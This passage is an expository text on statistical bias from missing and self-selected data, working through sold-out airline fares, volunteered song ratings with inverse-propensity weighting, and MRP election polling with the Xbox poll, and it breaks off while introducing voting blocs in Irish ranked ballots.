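Airline passengers often violate IIA, because many of them buy the cheapest ticket available. Suppose a flight has a cheap fare and an expensive one. While both are on sale, 47 people buy the cheap fare and one buys the expensive one. The cheap fare then sells out, and 24 people buy the expensive one. If four fifths of customers buy whichever ticket is cheapest, about 30 people came after the cheap fare sold out. But under the logit, the 47-to-1 ratio implies that hardly anyone likes the expensive fare. If the analyst assumes that four fifths of customers buy something when both fares are on sale, the model estimates that 312 people came after the cheap fare sold out, and that about 244 of them wanted it.

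Remenyi and Luo, who worked at the travel-technology company Sabre, report that demand is "grossly overestimated" when passengers behave roughly like this. If passengers always take the lowest price, the 2012 algorithm doesn't converge. In the example, if nobody bought the expensive fare while the cheap one was open, the expensive fare's estimated weight would fall toward zero and the estimated crowd would grow toward infinity.

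A shop that records the time of each sale and counts its visitors can check the assumption. Among the first 60 customers in the earlier example, 18 bought B and 12 left without buying, so under IIA, 60% of customers should buy B once A sells out. Of the next 40 customers, 24 did, which is exactly 60%. If A and B had been close substitutes, like the two vans, everyone who wanted A would have taken B, and about 32 of the 40 would have bought it. If nobody who wanted A would accept B, about 12 would have bought it. Stock-outs are also useful experiments, because they change which products are available without the shop having to withdraw one.

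Random coefficients would make it possible to estimate from the data which of these patterns holds, but they complicate the calculation when stock-out times are unknown. The method with clocks needs IIA to hold for the whole population, and Wang and colleagues think a single integral is unlikely to be enough once customers' tastes differ. In 2010, Musalem and colleagues allowed for varied tastes by sampling possible purchase sequences, taking the number of customers as given. Even when all customers were assumed to have the same tastes, a similar sampling method took between two and ten minutes for ten products in Wang and colleagues' tests, while the exact likelihood took about a second.

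## Song ratings given only by those who chose to rate

The average rating on a music service describes only the people who chose to rate. A listener who could have rated a song may have stayed silent because she disliked it, whereas a customer who finds a product sold out has no way to show that she wanted it.

Suppose 20% of listeners think a song is worth five stars, and half of them rate it. The other 80% think it is worth one star, and 5% of them rate it. Among 1,000 listeners, that makes 100 five-star ratings and 40 one-star ratings, so the service displays an average of

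$$\frac{100 \times 5 + 40 \times 1}{140} = 3.9.$$

The average opinion is $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$.

### Three kinds of missing ratings

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing. Let $X$ be every listener's opinion of every song, $X_{\text{obs}}$ the opinions recorded as ratings, and $R$ the record of which listeners rated which songs.

- Ratings are missing completely at random if $P(R \mid X) = P(R)$. This holds if a service draws songs by lot and every listener answers.
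- They are missing at random if $P(R \mid X) = P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$, so that the chance depends only on recorded ratings. An example is a player that drops an artist once a listener has given one of her songs one star.
- They are missing not at random if the chance also depends on unrecorded opinions, as in the example above.

If ratings are missing at random, the likelihood splits into $P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$ and $P(X_{\text{obs}})$, and only the second factor depends on preferences, so an analyst can fit a model of preferences without modelling who rates. A simple average can still be wrong. For example, if a music player stops playing artists to listeners who rated them poorly, mostly fans will rate those artists' later songs. A good model corrects for this by predicting each listener's missing ratings from her earlier ones.

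### The Yahoo! study

Listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, could rate the current song from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) compared these volunteered ratings with ratings that listeners gave to songs the researchers had assigned at random.

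For three weeks in 2006, listeners in the United States could join the study through a link in the player. Each participant answered a survey and then rated ten songs, and could play a 30-second clip of each. The researchers drew these songs at random from a set of 1,000, which they had picked at random from songs with at least 500 ratings. 35,786 people contributed data, and the main analysis used the 5,400 who already had at least ten ratings on record.

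Nearly 65% of participants said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The share who said they rated songs "very often" was 94% for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

Marlin and colleagues published the two rating distributions as bar charts. The table uses later figures from Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*. The volunteered shares are calculated from their estimates of how often listeners rated songs at each level.

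| Stars | Volunteered ratings | Randomly assigned songs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 51% |
| 2 | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 16% | 6% |
| 5 | 25% | 3% |
| Average | 2.9 | 1.8 |

In about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song both in the survey and while listening to the radio, and the two ratings agreed well. This suggests that people don't rate more harshly just because they are in a survey. The songs were chosen at random, but the participants had volunteered, so the results may not describe listeners who never rate anything.

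As Marlin and colleagues acknowledge, the gap between the distributions doesn't prove that ratings were missing not at random. The player chose songs partly based on earlier ratings, which could produce a gap even if ratings were missing at random. The survey answers are stronger evidence, because most participants said their opinions affected whether they rated.

### A model that learns from silence

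The researchers then built a mixture model of preferences that includes the chance of rating. A listener of type $z$ thinks song $m$ is worth $v$ stars with probability $\beta_{vmz}$. She rates a song she thinks is worth $v$ stars with probability $\mu_v$. For a listener of type $z$, each song then contributes one factor to the likelihood:

$$\gamma_{mz} = \begin{cases} \mu_v\, \beta_{vmz} & \text{if she gave it } v \text{ stars,} \\ \sum_{v} (1-\mu_v)\, \beta_{vmz} & \text{if she did not rate it.} \end{cases}$$

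Because of the second line, a listener's silence is evidence about her opinion of the song. In the opening example, 860 of the 1,000 listeners are silent and 100 of those love the song, so knowing that a listener is silent lowers the probability that she loves it from 20% to about 12%. An EM algorithm fits the model by treating both the types and the missing opinions as hidden data.

The researchers estimated $\mu_v$ using 400 participants kept out of the main test. They divided the share of all listener-song pairs with a recorded $v$-star rating by the share of random ratings with $v$ stars. In the opening example, this gives $10\%/20\% = 50\%$ for five stars and $4\%/80\% = 5\%$ for one star. On LaunchCast, the estimates were 1.4%, 1.1%, 2.7%, 6.3% and 22.5% for one to five stars.

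These chances seem to conflict with the survey, in which most people said they very often rated songs they hated. But the survey asked about songs people had heard, whereas $\mu_v$ also includes the chance of hearing the song at all. LaunchCast listeners probably heard few songs they hated, because their ratings helped choose the music.

The researchers trained the model on about 218,000 volunteered ratings and tested it on 50,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. A mixture model that ignored the chance that a song would be rated was off by 1.21 stars on average. Including estimates of that chance lowered the average error to 0.71 stars, a reduction of over 40%.

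Much of that gain came from learning that most people dislike most songs. Given the distribution in the table, a program that predicted one star for every song would have been off by only about 0.83, achieving roughly three quarters of the improvement. The model that ignored the chance of rating was not given the 400 participants' random ratings, so the comparison also reflects the value of having them.

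### Weighting the ratings that exist

Inverse-propensity weighting uses the chances of rating without a model of preferences. A propensity $p_i$ is the probability that listener $i$'s opinion $y_i$ gets recorded, and each recorded rating counts $1/p_i$ times:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\ \text{rated}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

A listener's opinion enters the sum with probability $p_i$ and then counts $1/p_i$ times, so on average it counts once. In the opening example, the 100 five-star ratings count twice each and the 40 one-star ratings count 20 times each. They represent 200 and 800 listeners, respectively, so the estimated average is 1.8 stars.

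Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used such weights to judge programs that predict film ratings. They started from a complete set of ratings and revealed about 5% of it, favouring high ratings, so they knew every propensity. One program mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. The errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173 when calculated from the revealed ratings alone, which made the worse program look better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

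The weights remove bias at the cost of higher variance. If listeners decide independently whether to rate, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i^2\, \frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

which is large when some propensities are small. Suppose only 0.5% of the listeners who dislike the song rate it, instead of 5%. We'd then expect four one-star ratings among 1,000 listeners, each counting 200 times. The estimate's standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 0.41. If only two one-star ratings arrive by chance, the estimate is 1.4, and if six arrive, it is 2.2. Fewer complaints therefore produce a lower estimate, because the formula divides by all 1,000 listeners even when the weights add up to only 600.

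Dividing by the sum of the weights instead gives 2.3 with two complaints and 1.6 with six. This self-normalized version often has lower variance but adds a small bias. Another remedy, called clipping, sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 5%, each complaint counts 20 times, and four complaints give a self-normalized average of 3.9. This is closer to the truth than the displayed average of 4.8, but still about two stars too high.

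Weighting doesn't help if some opinions are almost never recorded. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied members of the film site MovieLens who guessed how they'd rate films they hadn't seen. The researchers weighted the guesses that members followed with a real rating, so that these would represent all 25,438 guesses. This balanced most of the characteristics they measured but hardly changed the overrepresentation of popular films, so they restricted the analysis to films with at least 195 earlier ratings.

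### Why volunteered ratings can't settle it

Both methods require knowing how likely people are to rate, and volunteered ratings don't determine this. In the opening example, everyone hears the song and most people dislike it, so the average opinion is 1.8 stars. A song with an average opinion of 3.9 stars could get the same 100 five-star and 40 one-star ratings from 1,000 listeners. This happens if 71% of them would give it five stars and 29% would give it one, but only 28% hear it and half of those rate it regardless of what they think.

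Without any assumption about the 860 listeners who gave no rating, the average opinion could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.8. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) points out that any data on a single partly observed variable are compatible with values missing completely at random. For data with more variables, *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) showed that each model in which values are not missing at random can be matched with one in which they are, and that both fit the recorded data equally well. The two models can still imply different things about the missing values.

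A small random sample can distinguish the two songs. If the service asks 20 randomly chosen listeners and all of them answer, we'd expect about four to give five stars to the disliked song and about 14 to the liked one. The service can also use the answers to estimate the propensities, with the same division that Marlin and colleagues used. Asking everyone to rate is not equivalent to random sampling, because people still choose whether to respond, but it can help. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) cites research in which such requests drew in customers with moderate experiences and made ratings more representative.

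In the Yahoo! study, the researchers also used EM to estimate the chances of rating along with the preferences, with a prior on those chances centred on the values from the random ratings. This gave a lower error than the model that ignored the chance of rating, but even a strong prior didn't bring the error close to 0.71. EM tended to settle on a solution in which listeners would have given almost every unrated song two stars. Since about 98% of the possible ratings were missing, assumptions about the missing ratings could easily dominate the fit.

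The alternative to random ratings is to assume something about who rates. In *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data*, Xie, Xue and Wang (2026) assume that whether someone rates a song doesn't depend on her opinion of that song, given her opinions of all the other songs and some unobserved factors. They prove that this assumption identifies the full distribution, provided everyone has some chance of rating every song.

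They also tested their method on the Yahoo! data, where they acknowledge that the assumption probably fails. Its typical error (root mean squared error) on random songs was 1.181 stars, compared with 1.182 and 1.187 for two methods without such a guarantee. Always predicting 1.83 stars, the random songs' average, would have given an error of about 1.05. None of the three methods was given that average, though a few hundred random ratings would have been enough to estimate it.

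### When the song matters as well as the opinion

If the chance of rating a song depends only on how many stars a listener would give it, a hit and an obscure track that the listener likes equally are equally likely to be rated. Many corrections assume instead that the chance depends only on the item's popularity. Huang and colleagues point out that a skewed record fits either explanation. A few songs may collect most of the ratings because people rate what they like and like few songs. Ratings may also be high because people mostly rate popular songs, which happen to be better.

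The two are hard to separate because popularity and ratings go together. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, found that high ratings were concentrated on popular items in datasets of books, films, restaurants and local businesses. Vernade and Cappé (2015), in *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation*, estimated the relationship in small groups of film raters. A typical value in their results implies that a film with twice as many ratings should average about 0.17 stars more. They used this relationship to improve estimates for films with few ratings, but doing so would unfairly lower the estimate for a good film that few people have heard of.

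Huang and colleagues let the propensity depend on both the item and the rating. For the Yahoo! data, they had to estimate 5,000 propensities, one for each combination of song and star rating, from 2,700 random ratings. So they added a small constant to the count for each combination, a simple form of partial pooling that pulls the songs' estimates towards each other. They also used a dataset in which 290 people each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 picked at random. The table shows the mean squared error on random items, with all four versions fitted by the same procedure.

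| Chance of rating depends on | Yahoo! songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.83 | 1.20 |
| The item | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| The rating | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.10 |

For the songs, nearly all of the gain came from correcting for the rating's effect on selection. Correcting for the item's effect as well reduced the error by only about 1%. Even the best version's error was only 13% lower than the 1.11 that would have come from predicting 1.83 stars for every song. Correcting for both is still safer when nobody knows what drives selection. In simulations where only the item affected selection, correcting for the rating alone made predictions worse, but correcting for both did not.

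An item's age can matter too. Huang, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2022), in *It Is Different When Items Are Older*, found that films on MovieLens get most of their ratings soon after release and that their average rating changes as they age. In that case, weights that ignore age remain biased.

### Groups that differ in taste and in readiness to rate

Ratings can be missing not at random even if no listener's opinion of a song affects whether she rates it. Suppose half of a service's listeners are enthusiasts, who rate half of all songs, and half are casual listeners, who rate 5%. An experimental track would get five stars from 80% of enthusiasts and 20% of casual listeners if they all rated it, and one star from the rest. For a ballad, the percentages are reversed. The table shows the ratings 1,000 listeners would produce.

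| Song | Five-star ratings | One-star ratings | Displayed average | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental track | 205 | 70 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Ballad | 70 | 205 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

If the service knows who belongs to which group, it can average the ratings within each group and give both groups equal weight, much as pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample. If it doesn't know this, the group is what *PUID* (2026) calls a hidden confounder, and propensities estimated without it are wrong.

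A random sample of ratings doesn't fully solve this. Across the two songs, listeners record 27.5% of their five-star opinions and 27.5% of their one-star opinions. A correction based only on the number of stars would therefore show no selection and leave both averages wrong. If the service instead estimated the chances of recording an opinion from the experimental track alone, it would get 41% for five stars and 14% for one star. Using those figures to correct the ballad's average would lower it from 2.0 to 1.4, further from the truth.

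Estimating separate chances for each song, as Huang and colleagues do, gives both songs the correct average of 3.0 if there are enough random ratings, but it gets the group averages wrong. For the experimental track, the weighted average would be 3.3 among enthusiasts, whose true average is 4.2, and 1.3 among casual listeners, whose true average is 1.8. A service that recommends songs to individuals needs accurate group averages.

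### A newer test with random videos

Researchers still test new methods on the Yahoo! ratings from 2006, as in *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026). *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2022 log from a short-video service that sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one. In that log, the recommender, rather than the viewer's willingness to rate, determined which reactions were recorded.

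The comparison covered the same 12,472 people and 5,486 videos in both parts of the log. On average, people watched 34% of a video when the recommender chose it and 13% when it was chosen at random. About 73% of the gap between category averages came from people watching different amounts of the same videos. The rest came from the recommender showing some videos more often than others. The log doesn't record where in the list a random video appeared, so position may explain part of the difference.

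The ranking of the 38 video categories was more reliable than the averages. Seven of the ten most-watched categories were the same in both parts of the log. The researchers then subtracted each viewer's own average and shifted the results to match the overall average for random videos. This removed 80% of the error in the category averages but only 21% in the differences between categories, and it didn't reliably improve the ranking.

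Correcting those differences required random data on each category. Zhang and colleagues estimated corrections from nine days in late April and applied them to the first eight days of May. The average error was 0.053 with one correction for all categories and 0.025 with a separate correction for each. This test covered only viewers who came back in May and appeared in both parts of the log.

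## Opinion polls with few respondents in each group

Pollsters weight each group's average answer by the group's share of the population, as the music service could do with enthusiasts and casual listeners. This method, called poststratification, works only if the people within a group are alike, so pollsters have to divide the population finely, by age, sex, education, state and more. Most of the groups contain only a few respondents or none, and pollsters fill the gaps with answers from similar groups.

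A poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console was an unusually hard test of this approach. In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, Xbox users could say once a day whether they would vote for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analyzed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and 65% of respondents were under 30, compared with 19% of voters.

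A huge sample doesn't correct such a skew. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* magazine received over two million replies to a mail-in poll, mostly from its subscribers and from people with cars or telephones. It predicted a landslide for Alf Landon, who lost every state except Maine and Vermont. The raw Xbox answers pointed to a landslide for Romney, but Obama won 52% of the two-party vote. Polls that start from a random sample can also be skewed if few people respond, and by one measure the response rate of US telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012.

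### Multilevel regression and poststratification

The Xbox researchers used multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. They divided the electorate into 176,256 cells, one for each combination of sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Each day's estimate used four days of interviews, about 67,000 on average, so more than 60% of the cells must typically have been empty.

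The first step is a hierarchical model that predicts the answer in every cell, including the empty ones. Among people who support one of the two main candidates, let $p_j$ be the share in cell $j$ who support Obama. The model is

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_j + b^{\text{state}}_j + b^{\text{sex}}_j + b^{\text{age}}_j + \cdots,$$

where $v_j$ is Obama's 2008 vote share in the cell's state. Each of the eight characteristics has its own $b$ term. The effects of the four age groups, for example, come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that the researchers estimate from the data. The model therefore needs only 74 such effects to describe 176,256 cells. A second model of the same form predicts how many people support either main candidate.

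The second step weights each cell's prediction $\hat y_j$ by the number of voters $N_j$ in that cell:

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_j N_j\, \hat y_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

To estimate opinion among women or in Ohio, the analyst sums over only that group's cells. The weights usually come from a census, but US census data don't record party. The researchers instead used exit polls of 101,638 voters from 2008, which meant assuming that the electorate had the same make-up four years later. The weights were also rough, because there were more cells (176,256) than voters polled, so many cells were empty.

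### How far a small group moves towards the average

A single group shows how partial pooling works. Suppose that groups' true means vary around a shared mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and that answers within a group vary around its true mean $\theta$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If $n$ respondents from the group have an average answer of $\bar y$, and both kinds of variation are roughly normal, the logarithm of the posterior for $\theta$ is, up to a constant,

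$$-\frac{n(\bar y - \theta)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(\theta - \mu)^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

The first part penalizes distance from the group's own answers and the second penalizes distance from the shared mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2}\,\bar y + \dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\,\mu}{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2} + \dfrac{1}{\tau^2}}.$$

This is an average of the two means, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) uses an equivalent formula to explain MRP.

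Suppose 80% of a group's respondents support a policy and the shared mean is 50%. The within-group variance is 0.25, as for a yes/no question that divides people evenly, and the between-group variance is 0.01. With five respondents, the group's own mean has precision $5/0.25 = 20$ and the shared mean has precision $1/0.01 = 100$, so the estimate is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 0.5}{120} = 0.55.$$

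With 500 respondents, the group's own precision is 2,000 and the estimate is 0.79. In both cases, the shared mean carries the same weight as 25 respondents. The last two columns of the table give the typical error across many groups that vary as assumed.

| Respondents | Weight on own mean | Estimate | Typical error, own mean only | Typical error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0.55 | 22 points | 9 points |
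| 25 | 50% | 0.65 | 10 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 80% | 0.74 | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 95% | 0.79 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

For most small groups, pulling the estimate towards the average greatly improves it, because a mean of 80% among five people is usually due to chance. But a small group whose true support is 80% will look nearly average. With five respondents, its estimate will be 55% on average, and when it is exactly 55%, the 95% interval runs from 37% to 73%, which excludes the true value. Under the assumed normal distribution, only about one group in 370 is this far from the shared mean, but five answers are too few to tell whether a particular group is one of them.

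### How accurate the Xbox estimates were

On the day before the election, the adjusted national estimate was off by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points and the median was 1.8. The researchers also compared their estimates for 149 pairs of characteristics, such as young Hispanics, with the 2012 exit polls, and the median difference was 2.4 points. Presumably few women aged 65 and over were playing on an Xbox, but the researchers estimated Obama's support in that group at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit polls.

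The estimates for other groups were less accurate. Obama's estimated support was 7 points too high among White moderates and about 3 points too high among both White men and White women. White voters were a large majority of the electorate, so errors among other voters must have cancelled much of this overestimate to leave a national error of 0.6 points. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the estimates for particular groups are accurate.

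In *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues compared MRP with raking, the most common way to correct a skewed sample. Raking adjusts respondents' weights until the totals for each characteristic match the electorate, without matching every combination of characteristics. Raking turned the Romney landslide into a plausible result, but consistently showed more support for Obama than the average of conventional polls. It can also give a few people very large weights. Matching the electorate's sex ratio alone makes each woman in the Xbox sample count about 15 times as much as each man.

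The MRP estimates weren't real forecasts, because the team analyzed the data after the election, as Goel (2013) acknowledges in *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*. He insists that they didn't cheat. They used only data available before the vote, but they knew the result while building the model.

### When supporters of one side stop answering

MRP assumes that the respondents in a cell resemble the people in it who didn't respond. An older woman who answers political questions on a games console may be unusual in many ways. But if the model also includes her party, ideology and last vote, those differences should matter less.

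Weighting by party is especially useful because Democrats and Republicans don't always answer polls at the same rate. Suppose an electorate is 45% Democrats, 45% Republicans and 10% independents. The Democratic candidate has the support of 95% of Democrats, 5% of Republicans and half of independents, or 50% overall. After she does badly in a debate, 8% of Democrats answer the poll, along with 9% of independents and 10% of Republicans. Her measured support falls to 45.5% although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting by party restores it to 50%.

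Something like this happened in 2012. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party and found that little of the movement in the polls reflected real changes of opinion. Andrew Gelman, who worked on the Xbox study, reports strong evidence of the same bias in both 2012 and 2016, when a party's share of support in a poll was highly correlated with its share of the respondents.

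Pollsters disagree about adjusting for party, because people can change party along with their vote, and the adjustment would then hide a real shift. The Xbox poll avoided part of this problem by asking people their party only once, before their first interview. Adjusting for party also can't correct for differences in who answers within each party group. If independents are evenly split, but those who favour the leading candidate are twice as likely to answer, the trailing candidate's support among independents looks like 33%, and weighting by party doesn't correct this. As with the song ratings, these answers are missing not at random.

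A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng shows how little selection it takes to ruin a large sample. Let $f$ be the fraction of the population in the sample, $s$ the standard deviation of opinion, and $\rho$ the correlation across the population between a person's opinion and being in the sample. The error of the raw average is exactly

$$\bar y_{\text{sample}} - \bar y_{\text{population}} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\; s.$$

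Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, consider a poll of three million people from a population of 300 million. If $\rho$ is only 0.005, the poll is about as accurate as a random sample of 400. $\rho$ can't be estimated from the sample alone.

### A test with a known answer

Kawano and colleagues also tested how well different corrections work when selection depends on something the analyst hasn't measured. They treated 1,475,631 Californians' records from a US census survey as the whole population and drew samples of about 74,000 people from it. Each person's chance of selection depended on their income relative to the poverty line. The researchers then used the samples to estimate public health coverage in 281 areas, with corrections that used age, race, sex and area, but not income. They chose three strengths of selection to match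 the errors that an earlier study had found in real online panels.

| Selection | Error of the raw average | Random sample of equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 3.0 points | about 255 people |
| Typical | 6.1 points | about 64 people |
| Extreme | 19.0 points | about 7 people |

The version of MRP tested also uses each cell's estimated chance of joining the sample as a predictor. Under favourable and typical selection, it did nearly as well as a similar model fitted to a random sample one-tenth as large. Under extreme selection, it failed, and its 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. Methods that weighted people using their chance of joining, estimated from the same characteristics, failed in the same way.

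Two approaches performed much better, and both needed a random sample in which people answered the same question. One included people's answers in the model of who joins the online sample, and it had the smallest errors at every strength of selection. The other used the online sample as a prior and gave it less weight the more it disagreed with the random sample. Under extreme selection, this second approach did about as well as the random sample alone.

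This was a simulation, and the corrections lacked predictors as strong as past vote was in the Xbox poll. But an analyst with only an online sample couldn't have told which of the three rows applied.

### Exchangeable groups and better predictors

Partial pooling also assumes that groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the answers, the analyst has no reason to expect one group to be higher than another. This is false of US states, since anyone would expect more support for Obama in Massachusetts than in Utah. The assumption is more believable once the model includes each state's 2008 vote, because states then only have to be exchangeable in how far they deviate from what that vote predicts. The model pulls the estimates for Utah and Massachusetts towards different predictions, each based on the state's past vote.

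A good predictor can rescue the small group from the earlier example. Suppose past results predict 75% support in that group, and groups deviate from such predictions with a variance of only 0.0025. The prediction then has a precision of 400, and with five respondents the estimate is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.8 + 400 \times 0.75}{420} = 0.75.$$

The respondents hardly affect this estimate, so it is only as good as the prediction.

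Goplerud and Auslen (2025), in *Multivariate MRP*, found a case in which the usual predictors failed. They pooled about 170,000 Americans' answers from three waves of a large survey and treated the results as the true values. They repeatedly drew samples of 2,000 people and used MRP to estimate how many residents of each state were Democrats, Republicans and independents. The estimates for independents varied far too little between states. The models' state-level predictors included the Democratic share of the presidential vote, which helps distinguish Democratic states from Republican ones but is little help in estimating how many people belong to neither party.

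Adding each state's party shares from an earlier survey reduced the average error by around 25% for independents, by 13% for Democrats and by 9% for Republicans. Goplerud and Auslen say that more complex models often reduce errors by 5% to 12%. Their figures come from studies of other quantities, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of predictors matters at least as much as the complexity of the model. Arletti and colleagues describe similar evidence from a 2013 study by Buttice and Highton, in which MRP became more accurate as the link between opinion and state-level predictors grew stronger, and characteristics of individuals made less difference.

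### Combinations that don't add up

The Xbox model adds the effects of sex, age and the other characteristics on the log-odds scale, with no terms for combinations of them. It therefore assumes that the gap between men and women on that scale is the same at every age. Suppose 40% of young men, 60% of young women and 50% of older men support a candidate. If the sample contains hardly any older women, the model will estimate that about 69% of older women support the candidate. If older women actually have the same preferences as older men, the true figure is 50%.

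More respondents wouldn't necessarily correct this. In the formula for a single group, the estimate approaches the group's own mean as the group grows, but the Xbox model has no separate term for each cell. It partially pools differences between characteristics and completely pools differences between combinations of them, so a cell's estimate can remain wrong even with thousands of respondents.

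In 2013 Ghitza and Gelman proposed deeper models that add terms for combinations of groups, such as older women. The terms for each kind of combination share a normal distribution with mean zero, so the model pulls the estimate for each combination towards the sum of the separate group effects. With many older women in the sample, the estimate would move from 69% towards 50%. With only five, it would stay near 69% unless departures from that sum were often large for other combinations.

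### When the census table is missing

Adding a characteristic to the model also requires knowing how many people have each combination of characteristics. Governments often publish separate tables instead, such as age by sex and education by region, to protect privacy. Analysts usually build the missing joint table by assuming the characteristics are independent, or by taking the relation between them from a national survey and assuming it holds everywhere.

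Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates possible under any joint table consistent with the published tables. Suppose half of a district's voters are under 40 and half support a party, but no table shows how many young voters support it. If the model predicts 90% support for a policy among the party's young voters and 50% among everyone else, overall support could range from 50%, if all the party's voters are older, to 70%, if they are all young. This resembles the Duncan-Davis bounds, but the predictions for each cell come from a survey.

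The range is wide because age and party interact in their effect on predicted support. If predicted support were instead 80% among the party's young voters, 60% among its older voters, 60% among other young voters and 40% among other older voters, each characteristic would add 20 points regardless of the other. Overall support would then depend only on the separate totals for age and party, and would be 60% whatever the joint table.

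Marbach applied the method to four Swiss referendums, using the census table of age, sex and education in each of the 26 cantons together with the parties' vote shares. The ranges were narrow compared with the differences between cantons. In three of the four referendums, even the least accurate estimates within the ranges had a smaller mean squared error than standard MRP, which weighted only by the census characteristics. But the model had no interactions between party and the other characteristics, and adding them widened the ranges substantially, so the missing table matters more for deeper models. The ranges take the model's predictions as given, so they don't account for any error from unrepresentative respondents.

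### Opinions on several questions at once

As with economic and social policy earlier, separate estimates for two questions don't show how many people hold a particular pair of opinions. A survey that asks everyone both questions contains this information, but a sample of 2,000 has few people with each pair of opinions in each state.

Goplerud and Auslen treat every combination of answers as one option in a multinomial logit. With three party categories and a yes/no question about banning assault rifles, there are six options, such as being a Democrat who supports the ban. Poststratification then gives the share of each combination in a state, and the researchers can calculate support within each party from these shares.

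They compared their method with an older one that first models party and then models opinion given party. With earlier party shares as a predictor, the new method's average error was nearly 10% lower for combinations of party and opinion, but only about 2% lower for opinion within a party. A third method, which modelled the two questions separately and assumed that the answers were independent among people with the same characteristics, did much worse. Its error for opinion within a party was about three times that of the older method, because people's party and policy views are related even within the same demographic group.

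Each added question multiplies the number of options, so party and three yes/no questions would already require 24. Goplerud and Auslen fit such models in minutes by approximating the posterior, but the approximation generally misstates its uncertainty. They therefore don't assess how uncertain their estimates are, and they suggest repeatedly resampling the data to get a rough measure.

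## Voting blocs in ranked ballots

Irish voters number the candidates in order of preference but don't have to rank them all. Each ballot shows several preferences of the same person, unlike a poll with one question. In *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, Gormley and Murphy (2007) used only such rankings to look for blocs of voters with similar preferences.

During the 1997 presidential campaign, polling companies ran seven polls of roughly 1,000 people each, and an exit poll reached 2,498 voters. All eight polls asked people to rank the candidates, who numbered five by the end. In the 2002 general election, the Dublin West constituency tried out electronic voting, and its 29,988 ballots are public. Nine candidates ran for three seats, and 7,498 votes guaranteed a seat. Officials eliminated the weakest candidates in turn and transferred each of their ballots to the next-ranked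 candidate still in the race. They also transferred votes that winners didn't need.

### Ballots that stop early

Gormley and Murphy assume that voters in each bloc follow the same Plackett-Luce model. Candidate $j$ has a weight $p_{kj}$ in bloc $k$. The weights in a bloc add up to one, so a candidate's weight is also her share of the bloc's first preferences. If a voter ranks $n$ of the $N$ candidates, and $c(t)$ is the candidate in place $t$, her ballot has probability

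$$P(x \mid p_k) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_{k,c(t)}}{\sum_{s=t}^{N} p_{k,c(s)}}.$$

Suppose a bloc gives Mary McAleese a weight of 0.58 and Mary Banotti 0.25. A ballot that ranks McAleese first, Banotti second and nobody else has probability $0.58 \times 0.25/0.42 = 0.35$, which is the total probability of all complete rankings that begin with those two names. The formula therefore places unranked candidates below every ranked one, in an unknown order.

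The model has no term for a voter's decision to stop ranking. It assumes that the missing preferences are missing at random, so that voters who stop would have continued in the same way as voters whose ballots begin alike. Suppose 100 voters put A first, and half of them like B second best while the other half like C. If everyone who likes B second best writes it down, but half of those who like C stop after A, the ballots show 50 second preferences for B and 25 for C. The model would estimate that two thirds of these voters prefer B to C, although only half do.

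The Dublin West count suggests that how soon voters stop ranking candidates depends on whom they support. When officials eliminated McDonald of Sinn Féin, 19% of her ballots ranked none of the five candidates who could still receive her votes. When they eliminated Morrissey of the Progressive Democrats, the figure was 13%, even though only three candidates could still receive his votes. Gormley and Murphy also suggest that voters tended to rank McDonald first or not at all.

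### Four blocs in a presidential election

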